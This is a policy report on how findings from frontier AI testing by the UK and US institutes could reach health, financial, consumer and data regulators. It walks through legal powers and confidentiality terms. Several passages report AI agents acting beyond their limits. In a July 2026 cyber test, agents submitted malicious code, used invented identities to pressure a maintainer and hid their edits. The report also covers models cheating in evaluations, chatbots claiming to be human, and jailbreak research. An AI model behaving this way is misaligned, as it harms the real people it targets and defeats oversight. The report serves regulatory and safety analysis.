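# How findings from frontier AI testing can reach health, financial, consumer and data regulators

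## Why test findings do not reach sector regulators by default

A few companies build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, which power products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before releasing a new model, a developer often lets outsiders test it for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Government institutes do much of this testing, and private or non-profit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research do some. Regulators of medicines, banks, consumer markets and personal data usually have no part in it. They have legal powers over the hospitals, lenders and shops that will use the model, but no general right to learn what the testers found.

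The separation comes from the way governments set the testing up: as research, by consent of the companies, and with national security in mind.

### Who tests, and what a test produces

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, many from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

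The developer and the testing body first sign a testing agreement. The developer then gives the testers access to the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed so that they can measure what it can do if someone gets past its refusals. Some outside reviewers get more than 20 working days of access, some get less than a week, and some get no access before release. The testers set the model tasks, attack any remaining safeguards, and read the records of what it did.

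The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published several kinds of findings. Some concern capabilities, such as the finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step cyber-attack simulations. Others concern safeguards. In February 2026, AISI built an automated technique that produces "universal jailbreaks", inputs that defeat a model's defences across many requests. Findings can also concern behaviour. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Tests can also go wrong, and AISI published an incident report after AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026.

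A test finding holds for one version of a model, under one set of safeguards and one budget of computing power, so it does not certify that the model is safe or unsafe. AISI showed in 2026 that raising the usual cap on computing power changes the capability that a test measures, and it found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A bank supervisor who received only the score would need a lot of explanation to interpret it.

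The developer usually learns of a finding first. AISI's staff share results with the company, and "they try to fix it, report something back to us", an AISI computer scientist told The Star. Ministers regard this exchange as the main benefit of testing. In a written answer of April 2026, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that AISI's findings lead to tangible changes in models before deployment (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This is a real result, but it means that the company can fix a fault before any regulator has reason to ask about it. The company also decides what to do about the finding.

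### The legal position of AISI and CAISI

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government and has no regulatory powers. It describes itself as a research organisation that exists to inform governments. Until the summer of 2026 it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* set out in July how the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government. Older documents, and the page where AISI describes itself, still name the old department. An official who wants a sharing protocol with AISI now has to negotiate with the Cabinet Office.

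The move did not change what AISI can demand. AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on developers' goodwill, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) pointed out that, while testing stays voluntary, a company can keep a new model from AISI until it is on sale, stay silent about incidents, or do nothing when it disagrees with the government about a model's risks. The company's freedom to do nothing matters most to a sector regulator. If AISI thinks a weakness is serious and the developer does not, AISI can argue, publish where its agreements allow, or tell ministers, but it cannot order the developer to do anything.

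CAISI also relies on developers' consent. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, bringing the total to five developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the government had renegotiated the earlier agreements to match new instructions from the commerce secretary. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

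The centre is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to its official NIST page. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" in government use. His preferred term is "Super Intelligence". The testing agreements of May 2026 predate the change, and CAISI remains the familiar name.

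The centre's line of command is also changing. In October the administration was planning to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A month later the centre still had no permanent head. This leaves it unclear whether a sector regulator in Washington should ask the acting director, the Commerce Department or the White House.

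Both bodies also cover a narrower range of subjects than their names suggest. CAISI's evaluations concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. When ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's name in 2025, the UK government told Parliament in a letter that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". A data protection authority that wants to know whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, or a financial regulator worried about discriminatory lending, may be waiting for a finding that AISI has not set out to produce. A channel for sharing findings cannot fix that, although regulators could use it to request such work.

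### The regulators, and regulation at the point of use

Sector regulators are older than the testing bodies and very different from them. Each has legal powers in only one field, usually including the power to demand information and impose penalties.

| Field | UK example | US example | What they police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Medicines and medical devices, including some diagnostic software |
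| Finance | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | How financial firms treat customers (FCA); the soundness and conduct of national banks (OCC) |
| Consumer protection | Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Misleading claims and unfair commercial practices |
| Personal data | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | California Privacy Protection Agency | How organisations collect and use personal data |

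The last American example is a state body because the United States has no general data protection authority at federal level.

British policy is that these existing regulators should deal with most AI "at the point of use". The law applies to how an organisation uses a system in a particular setting, and the regulator for that setting enforces it. If a bank builds a chatbot on a frontier model and it gives customers bad advice about loans, the FCA takes this up with the bank, under the same rules that would apply if a clerk had given the advice. The FCA needs no special AI law to do this and need not know much about the model. Its roadmap for AI in retail financial services, which Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) reported in July, follows this approach.

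The arrangement makes sense because a model that is harmless in a shop may be dangerous in a clinic, and the clinic's regulator is better placed to judge. But it involves the regulator late. The minister, Narayan, acknowledged this on 25 February in evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Baroness Chakrabarti asked which UK regulators could block an AI system if someone had identified serious risks during its development. Narayan gave one example, the conditions that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 places on automated decision-making, and said that much of the rest relies on checking compliance afterwards. Chakrabarti said that Britain has no prior approval regime for AI like the one it has for medicines. Narayan did not dispute this, and said that AISI's work with developers before release, together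 with enforcement after release, was "an appropriate starting position".

Narayan also stressed that developers are not outside the law. Data protection and equality rules apply to them, so the ICO, for example, can regulate a developer directly where it handles personal data. Still, the combination the minister described works only if AISI and the regulators share information. AISI learns about models before release but has no enforcement powers. Enforcement falls to the regulators, who mostly start looking after release, and at the firm that uses the model rather than its developer. A bank using a model may know no more about the model's weaknesses than the developer has chosen to publish.

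### Who has actually received the findings

On 29 January 2026, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government in a House of Lords debate on superintelligent AI. In the extracts reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), she said that AISI tells the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and other security bodies what it learns about the gravest risks, so that the government can act on it. Earlier in the speech she praised the ICO, Ofcom and the FCA for their work on AI, but she did not name them among the recipients of AISI's evidence.

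Lloyd mentioned two bodies through which the government works with regulators on AI: the Regulatory Innovation Office and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and Ofcom coordinate their work. Osborne Clarke's *UK Regulatory Outlook July 2026* (2026) noted that the forum shared insights that month into how regulators themselves use generative AI. Lloyd described the forum as a way to build up regulators' capabilities, which is different from passing on test findings, and the MHRA is not a member, although the forum seems a natural place to share a finding.

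The closest thing to a counter-example came four weeks later, when Narayan told the human rights committee that AISI "co-ordinates and often speaks to representatives in Ofcom", the communications regulator, which enforces the Online Safety Act. (The transcript is uncorrected, so neither the minister nor the members had had the chance to amend it.) This is evidence of frequent contact, but only weak evidence of a channel for test findings. Narayan mentioned no written protocol, no duty to pass anything on and no record of what Ofcom had received. Narayan gave Ofcom as an example and did not name a health, financial, consumer or data regulator. Conversations of this kind may work very well, but they depend on the people who have them and may stop when one of those people changes jobs.

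On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) sent its most prominent message of the year, a letter to the prime minister, who read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day and then published it. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces a passage read out at the session, which warns that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. Ministers can pass such a warning to the regulators, but they would have to decide to do so each time.

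The pattern is similar in the United States, where sector regulators are even less visible. NIST names the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies as CAISI's evaluation partners. Evaluators from across government give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security. CAISI also has a memorandum with the General Services Administration to support evaluation when the government buys AI, but that agency is a purchaser, not a sector regulator. NIST's list of partners is open-ended, so the FDA and the FTC may still receive findings, but their absence from it suggests that nobody designed the arrangement with them in mind. CAISI is also tasked with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which may make it reluctant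 to share findings with British or European regulators.

Publication fills part of the gap. Any regulator can read AISI's website, and some of the work there is useful outside national security, such as a method for measuring how far models can help with fraud and a study of whether AI systems admit to being AI when a user asks. But a regulator who relies on publication gets only what the testing body chooses to publish and its agreements with developers permit, at a time that suits them. The US body, CAISI, also publishes less than it did. By August 2026, according to ABC News, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. CAISI still issues general guidance on how to evaluate models, but this will not help a regulator who needs to know about a specific one.

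The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, gave the most direct explanation in a report of 13 July 2026. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute said AISI has world-class technical capacity but relies on voluntary cooperation and is "disconnected from regulatory action", which leaves a gap between identifying risks and preventing them. The institute recommends a dedicated regulator with its own powers.

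The ministerial record largely supports the diagnosis, with one qualification. Testing does prevent some harm, because developers repair faults that AISI shows them. Harm can still follow when the developer cannot or will not make the repair, or when someone else needs to act. If a new model is very good at imitating a customer's voice on the telephone, the developer can add a filter, but the banks may need to change how they identify callers, and their regulator can press them to do it. MPs have so far paid more attention to AISI's lack of access than to this problem. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten critical gaps in the British framework, including model access, incident reporting and the power to halt a release, but not the passing of findings to existing regulators.

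### What wider sharing may cost

AISI and CAISI have their information only because developers give them access, which makes it difficult to send everything to everyone with a legal interest. A developer that lets them test an unreleased model with its safeguards off exposes trade secrets and embarrassing weaknesses. It does so partly because the testers are researchers who will help fix what they find. If the same finding may appear a month later in an FTC investigation or an ICO penalty notice, the company's lawyers will be more cautious about the next request. Without refusing it, they can offer less time, a less revealing form of access, or stricter terms on onward disclosure, which is when the first recipient passes information to anyone else.

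The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. A developer may see little difference between AISI becoming a regulator and AISI passing findings to one if the penalty is the same. AISI's access to models is already fragile. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not offer AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model in September 2026. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that in October the White House reversed a decision to block British testing of advanced American models.

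If a finding stays with the developer and the security agencies, the MHRA cannot use it to judge a diagnostic tool, nor can the FCA use it to identify which of a bank's checks no longer work. Sharing findings with sector regulators makes each one more useful, but it might also lead developers to cooperate less with testing, which would leave fewer findings to share. It is hard to know how strongly developers would react, because so little of this sharing has visibly happened. Much would depend on what the testing body sends, to whom, and what the recipient may then do with it.

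## Deciding which regulator needs which finding

A testing body that finds something worrying in a model has to decide who should hear of it besides the developer and the security agencies. Since each extra recipient may make developers warier, it should tell only those who can use the information. Three questions sort most cases:

1. Does the finding bear on a duty that the regulator enforces?
2. Can the regulator do anything about it?
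3. Does the regulator already have the power to get the same facts from the developer?

A regulator has no use for a finding, however alarming, unless it has a relevant duty to enforce. The FTC, for example, does not need to know that a model gives good advice on culturing a virus. A regulator can act on a finding if it can order a firm to change its conduct, warn the public, or raise what it expects of the firms it supervises, and can do so while people are still using the version tested. Otherwise a general briefing or a published report will serve it just as well and use up less goodwill.

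A regulator's existing powers affect what the testing body should send more than whether it should send anything. If the regulator can demand the facts from the developer, the testing body need only suggest a question, such as how the model behaves when a user claims to be a doctor. This discloses far less than the test record would, and the regulator's own statute then governs the developer's answer, including its confidentiality and any rights of appeal. If the regulator has no such power, the testing body has to send the finding itself. The developer's objection will also be strongest in that case, because the regulator would be getting information that the legislature never entitled it to demand.

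The powers differ mainly in whom they bind.

| Regulator | Main power to demand information | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| MHRA | Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 | Mainly makers and suppliers of medical devices |
| FDA | Inspections and records requests under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Device makers |
| FCA and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) | Section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | Authorised financial firms |
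| Bank of England, PRA and FCA together | The Critical Third Parties regime | Nine designated suppliers |
| CMA | Schedule 5 to the Consumer Rights Act 2015 | Businesses and others with relevant information |
| FTC | Orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act | Most companies, but not banks |
| ICO | Information notices under section 142 of the Data Protection Act 2018 | Organisations that handle personal data, and anyone at all if the ICO suspects certain breaches |
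| European data protection authorities | Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that handle personal data |

In practice, all these powers depend on an official knowing what to ask, because a company's lawyers will answer only the questions they are asked.

### Medicines and medical devices

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that the way users phrase their input affects how sycophantic a model is, meaning how readily it agrees with them. A doctor who types "this looks like migraine, doesn't it?" may therefore get a different answer from one who lists the symptoms and asks for possible causes. If a company sells a diagnostic assistant built on such a model, the finding is relevant to its duty to show that the device is safe and performs as intended. The MHRA enforces that duty in Britain, and the FDA enforces its American equivalent. Both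 can press the maker to retest the product with leading questions, have it warn users, or get the product off the market.

Medical device regulators' powers mostly extend only to the device maker. A small firm that builds its device on a model from OpenAI or Google must answer the MHRA's questions, but it may truthfully reply that it does not know the answers. Incident reporting does not close this gap, because device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but not a weakness that has so far appeared only in a laboratory.

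Whether software counts as a medical device depends chiefly on the purpose its maker intends, which regulators judge from the label, the instructions and the advertising. A chatbot that its developer sells as a general assistant, with no medical claim, usually falls outside the definition, even if many users ask it about their symptoms. The MHRA could therefore do little with a finding about how that chatbot answers health questions. The CMA or the FTC may be better placed to act on the finding if the developer has misled customers about what the product can do.

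The same finding does concern the MHRA once a regulated device runs on that model. AISI has no obvious way of knowing which devices do, so it would help if the MHRA gave AISI a list of the models that regulated products depend on and kept it up to date.

Device law also gives regulators little power over an unreleased model, since no product on the market contains it. The FDA is somewhat better placed because it reviews many devices before sale. If a finding arrives while an application is open, the reviewer can ask the applicant about it when the applicant most wants to answer.

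### Banks and their suppliers

A model that is good at breaking into computer networks threatens every bank, including banks that use no AI. The FCA and the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, enforce operational resilience rules that require firms to be able to keep their most important services going through severe but plausible disruption. What is plausible depends on what attackers can do. Supervisors can respond to a finding about cyber capability by asking firms to fix software faster or run tougher attack exercises. EU financial regulators made a general appeal of this kind in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*.

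Section 165 lets the FCA and the PRA demand almost any relevant information from a bank, but the bank does not hold the developer's test results. This is a growing problem because banks buy so much of their AI from other companies. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, roughly those that matter most to the firm (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, November 2026).

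In 2023 Parliament gave financial regulators a partial way to reach suppliers without going through the bank. Under the Critical Third Parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure or disruption could affect many financial firms. It does this by regulations under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The three financial authorities then oversee the supplier directly and can demand information from it. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) reports that the regime's rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but apply to a company only once the Treasury has designated it. The rules therefore applied to no company for the first 18 months, until the Treasury made its first designations.

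Oversight of the first four companies began on 13 July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists them as Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA, Microsoft Ireland Operations and Oracle Corporation UK. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, bringing the total to nine. The government expects the number to stay small, although the law sets no limit.

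Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among the nine. Google and Microsoft build models, but the Treasury designated particular subsidiaries, and oversight covers only specific systemic services. A supervisor could use the regime to ask Google Cloud about an outage in a service that many banks share, but probably not to ask what AISI found when it tested an unreleased Gemini model.

The Treasury could designate a developer, but not quickly. HM Treasury (2024) expected about six months to pass between the regulators' recommendation and a final decision. By comparison, AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) cites an estimate that the length of cyber task that frontier models can complete has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Designation also doesn't suit many findings, because it is based on how the failure of a supplier's service would affect the financial system. A model that helps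 criminals rob banks is dangerous even if its service never fails and no bank has bought it.

For cyber capabilities, the PRA and the FCA have a duty to enforce and the means to act, but they usually cannot get the facts from the developer. Judged by the three questions, they have the strongest claim of any sector regulator to receive the finding itself.

### Consumer protection

Whether chatbots disclose that they are AI is a matter for consumer regulators. The AI Security Institute, which published a test of this behaviour in June 2026, pointed out that people who do not know they are talking to an AI may share sensitive information more freely or trust its advice too much. Wynne tested eight flagship models in *Is This a Bot?*. All eight hid their identity when the operator told them to. Without that instruction, seven still claimed to be human when the task rewarded it.

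If a shop tells its chatbot to pretend to be human, the CMA or the FTC can pursue the shop for misleading its customers. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 and section 5 of the FTC Act both prohibit misleading practices. An investigator doesn't need a testing body's help to establish this, because a few trial conversations and a demand for the shop's instructions would probably be enough. But if the model claims to be human without being told to, the shop may not know. Every other business that uses the model may have the same fault, and the developer is best placed to fix it. A testing body that finds this has good reason to tell the consumer regulator.

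The FTC could then get the details for itself. Section 6(b) lets it order a company to answer written questions about its business and conduct, even if it doesn't suspect the company of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta, about companion chatbots. This is the easiest power in the table to use on a developer, and it applies whether or not the model is on sale. But the process is slow. The commissioners have to approve the orders, staff have to draft the questions, and the companies need weeks or months to reply, by which time a newer model may be out. A short tip from CAISI about what to ask would help the FTC more than a long test report.

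The CMA can also demand information from a developer, and since April 2025 it has been able to decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Its position is weaker before a model is released, because consumer law deals with how traders treat consumers, and no consumer has yet been misled by a model that isn't on sale. A finding about an unreleased model can help the CMA prepare, but will rarely give it grounds for a case.

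### Personal data

Suppose AISI finds a kind of input that makes a model ignore its operator's instructions and reveal whatever documents it has open. An insurer that has connected the model to its customer records now has a security weakness. The UK version of the GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, and the ICO enforces this even against organisations that have been attacked. It has fined a water company almost £1 million, according to Slaughter and May's *cyber updates for your radar*. The ICO also expects organisations to have the five technical controls of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security scheme. None of the five was designed with chatbots in mind, so the ICO would learn from a finding like this about a weakness that its checklist may miss.

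The ICO can serve an information notice on the insurer. It can also serve one on the developer if the developer itself handles personal data or the ICO is investigating certain suspected breaches. European authorities can demand information from developers on similar terms. When a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its main European establishment normally takes the lead, so a testing body would have to work out which authority to approach.

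Data regulators can also examine a model earlier than most other regulators can. Training a model on text about real people uses personal data, whether or not the developer releases the model. The ICO can therefore ask what an unreleased model was trained on and what the developer did to stop it repeating that data.

The ICO's power to demand information is weakest in the areas where AISI's tests are strongest, such as cyber capability. A model's ability to write malicious software is not a use of anybody's data, so the ICO would struggle to justify demanding a developer's cyber test results merely because an attacker might one day use the model to steal records. It could still use the finding as a reason to expect better security from the organisations that hold the records.

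### Weighing need against the risk of disclosure

The three questions measure how much a regulator needs a finding, but not how much damage a leak could do. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) is the closest guide to that. It sorts testing information into what the British and American institutes should share with their counterparts abroad, what they should withhold, and what they should decide case by case.

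Thurnherr assumes that sharing would bring some benefit, then asks whether the information may include a company's proprietary material and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. The institute should share the information if both answers are no. If either answer is clearly yes, it should withhold the information for now, or perhaps share it with a single trusted ally. Unclear cases should be decided individually.

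Under this scheme, the institutes would by default share evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about running an institute. They would withhold proprietary details of models, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at developers, and the results of pre-deployment tests until the model is released. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, forecasts of future capabilities and, after a model's release, its pre-deployment test results.

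The scheme needs adjusting for domestic regulators. The FCA is not a geopolitical competitor, and its staff commit a crime if they disclose confidential information unlawfully, so a leak is less likely and would probably do less harm. But the ICO can fine OpenAI, which a foreign safety institute cannot do, so Thurnherr's worry that companies will stop confiding in the institutes applies more strongly when findings go to domestic regulators.

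Pre-deployment results are also most useful to a supervisor before the model comes out, because banks need time to prepare, but this is when Thurnherr would withhold them. A testing body can ease this conflict by sending less detail. Thurnherr acknowledges that the level of detail matters and that finer categories would leave fewer cases unclear. In the insurer example, the ICO needs to know that the weakness exists, which products have it and whether the developer has fixed it, but not which input triggers it. A bank supervisor can likewise prepare for a stronger class of attack without receiving a working method.

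Material that Thurnherr would share freely also deserves more attention than it gets. An official who has read AISI's evaluation standards will understand a two-line warning, but one without that background may only be confused by the full test record.

### A worked example: AISI's cyber tests of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the tests of 25 to 28 July 2026, in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations. It gives enough detail to try the sorting procedure on those tests.

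AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. The developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

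The agent had researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files, some of them harmful, to real people. Another agent left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

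AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs (8.2%). The two actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
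| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

The figure of 8.2% is correct, but it depends on the mix of models and would have been higher if AISI had given Mythos 5 more of the runs, so it is not a general rate at which AI agents misbehave. The runs were also not independent, because some agents picked up what others had left. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly believed it had to go beyond its intended limits to solve the task. This cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents did the same in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Even if every run had been a clean and separate trial, 9 out of 43 would be compatible with a true rate for Mythos 5 of anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

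A data regulator could conclude that an agent pursuing a technical goal may look up named individuals, write to them under false names and try to deceive them without being told to. An organisation that gives agents access to the internet should consider this data protection risk in its risk assessment, and the ICO could add that to its guidance now. The ICO might also have questions for AISI, whose machines ran the agents while they researched the maintainers. It can send an information notice to a government body as well as to a company.

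The ICO could not conclude that anyone had suffered a personal data breach. Data left a test system, but AISI's account does not identify it as personal. The ICO also could not infer that either developer had broken the law, or that the versions of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on public sale do the same things. AISI says the configurations it tested are not commercially available. In a passage of its technical report that Willison (2026) quotes, AISI also says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

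A bank supervisor could draw firmer lessons, mostly about controls. AISI had given the agents open internet access by default, had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and had not told the agents what was off limits online. Banks that run their own agents may have made the same mistakes, and the PRA can ask whether they have. The attack on the open-source project failed because a person read the code and was suspicious, and AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. Banks depend on open-source software, so a supervisor could reasonably ask how they check outside code.

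The supervisor could not estimate how often a bank's customer-service agent would behave like this, because such an agent has a different task, usually has narrower access, and normally runs with the developer's filters on. AISI did not run the same tasks with those filters on, so the test does not show whether they would have stopped the behaviour. Telling banks to prefer GPT-5.6 Sol to Mythos 5 would also be rash. The difference between the two models in these runs is large, but it comes from two ranges, some faulty instructions and a chain of connected events.

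Under the sorting procedure, both the ICO and the PRA should have been told about the incident. The ICO could have obtained much of the detail itself, but the PRA could not, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is a bank or a designated supplier. AISI briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre on the day of the discovery, according to Pinsent Masons, and notified GitHub and other affected parties before publishing its account in August. The named recipients do not include the ICO or any financial regulator, although the list may be incomplete.

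Supervisors probably learned of this incident mainly through the published report, and one who read it on the day it appeared was at most a few weeks late. But the incident was AISI's own, and AISI may not be as free to publish a weakness in a developer's unreleased model.

A regulator that received the August report would also have needed updates. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and tightened its controls on internet access. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). On 23 October AISI published a further study of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. This was the question a regulator most needed answered, and one that relied only on the August report would have missed the best available evidence on it.

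### How the computing budget changes a score

The July incident concerned behaviour, but many findings are scores, which can mislead even when the testers have made no mistake. One reason, which AISI warned about at the start of that month, is that testers cap the computing power an agent can use. They set the cap in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. If the agent reaches the cap before finishing, the attempt counts as a failure, although the agent might have succeeded with more tokens. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) highlighted the practical problem that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

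The token budget has a large effect on test results. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of narrow cyber tests were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. One of its simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with an 80% chance of success. For the most capable models, this rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. Two supervisors could therefore receive very different estimates for the same model if the tests used different budgets.

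For the PRA, the higher figure is usually the safer one to plan on, since a criminal gang targeting a bank can afford more tokens than a routine test uses, and token prices are falling. The MHRA has less reason to worry about this error, because on HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions, every model AISI tried stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. Even so, a good HealthBench score does not show that a particular diagnostic product is safe.

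If testers count runs in which a model cheated as successes, the score overstates the skill they meant to measure. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in AISI's cyber evaluations GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%. Some models searched the web for answers, and others attacked systems that were not the target. A bank may find the cheating more worrying than the score. A testing body that sends a regulator a score should also report the token budget, whether performance was still rising when the budget ran out, which safeguards were on, and how it treated the runs in which the model cheated.

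## Writing the confidentiality terms of a testing agreement

A testing body may know which regulator needs a finding but be unable to send it because it has promised the developer to keep the finding secret. That promise is normally part of the testing agreement. Developers and governments rarely publish these agreements, so an official drafting one has few precedents to copy and must work mainly from general law.

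### What is public about the existing agreements

The UK government has published three memoranda with developers, all from the former Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and none has terms on the confidentiality of test results. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) continues Anthropic's research with AISI. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) mentions a possible programme for sharing technical information, and work to "deepen knowledge across government" about what models can do. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) runs for 36 months and promises AISI priority access to Google's frontier models.

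All three are voluntary and have no legal force. Each leaves any binding agreements untouched, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that separate contracts contain the real terms. According to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, AISI also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that provides for shared data and joint publications, but the text does not appear to be public. The texts of Microsoft's 2026 agreements with AISI and CAISI do not appear to be public either. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* lists research aims, including studying how chatbots treat users in sensitive contexts. Health and consumer regulators would want those results, but Microsoft does not say who may see them. The memorandum that the Australian Government (2026) signed with Anthropic follows the British pattern in having no legal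 effect and leaving the details to separate arrangements.

In the United States, NIST has announced CAISI's agreements without publishing their texts. In its May 2026 announcement, NIST said that the agreements support testing in classified environments and that evaluators from across government may take part. An FDA specialist might therefore be able to join a test and learn the result directly, although NIST has not reported any such case.

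The public does not know how either institute's agreements define confidential information, who owns the results, which other bodies may receive them, whether the developer can veto disclosure or publication, whether the agreements make an exception for emergencies, or how long the confidentiality duties last. Even the list of models under test is partly secret. In January 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government gives no running commentary on which models it can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament).

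Freedom of information requests have not filled the gap. The closest attempt concerned a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, which the White House completed in the summer of 2026. Officials meant it to set confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure requirements, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported that the White House planned to show the details only to companies that might take part. Protect Democracy, an American campaign group, requested the text in August in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), and then sued.

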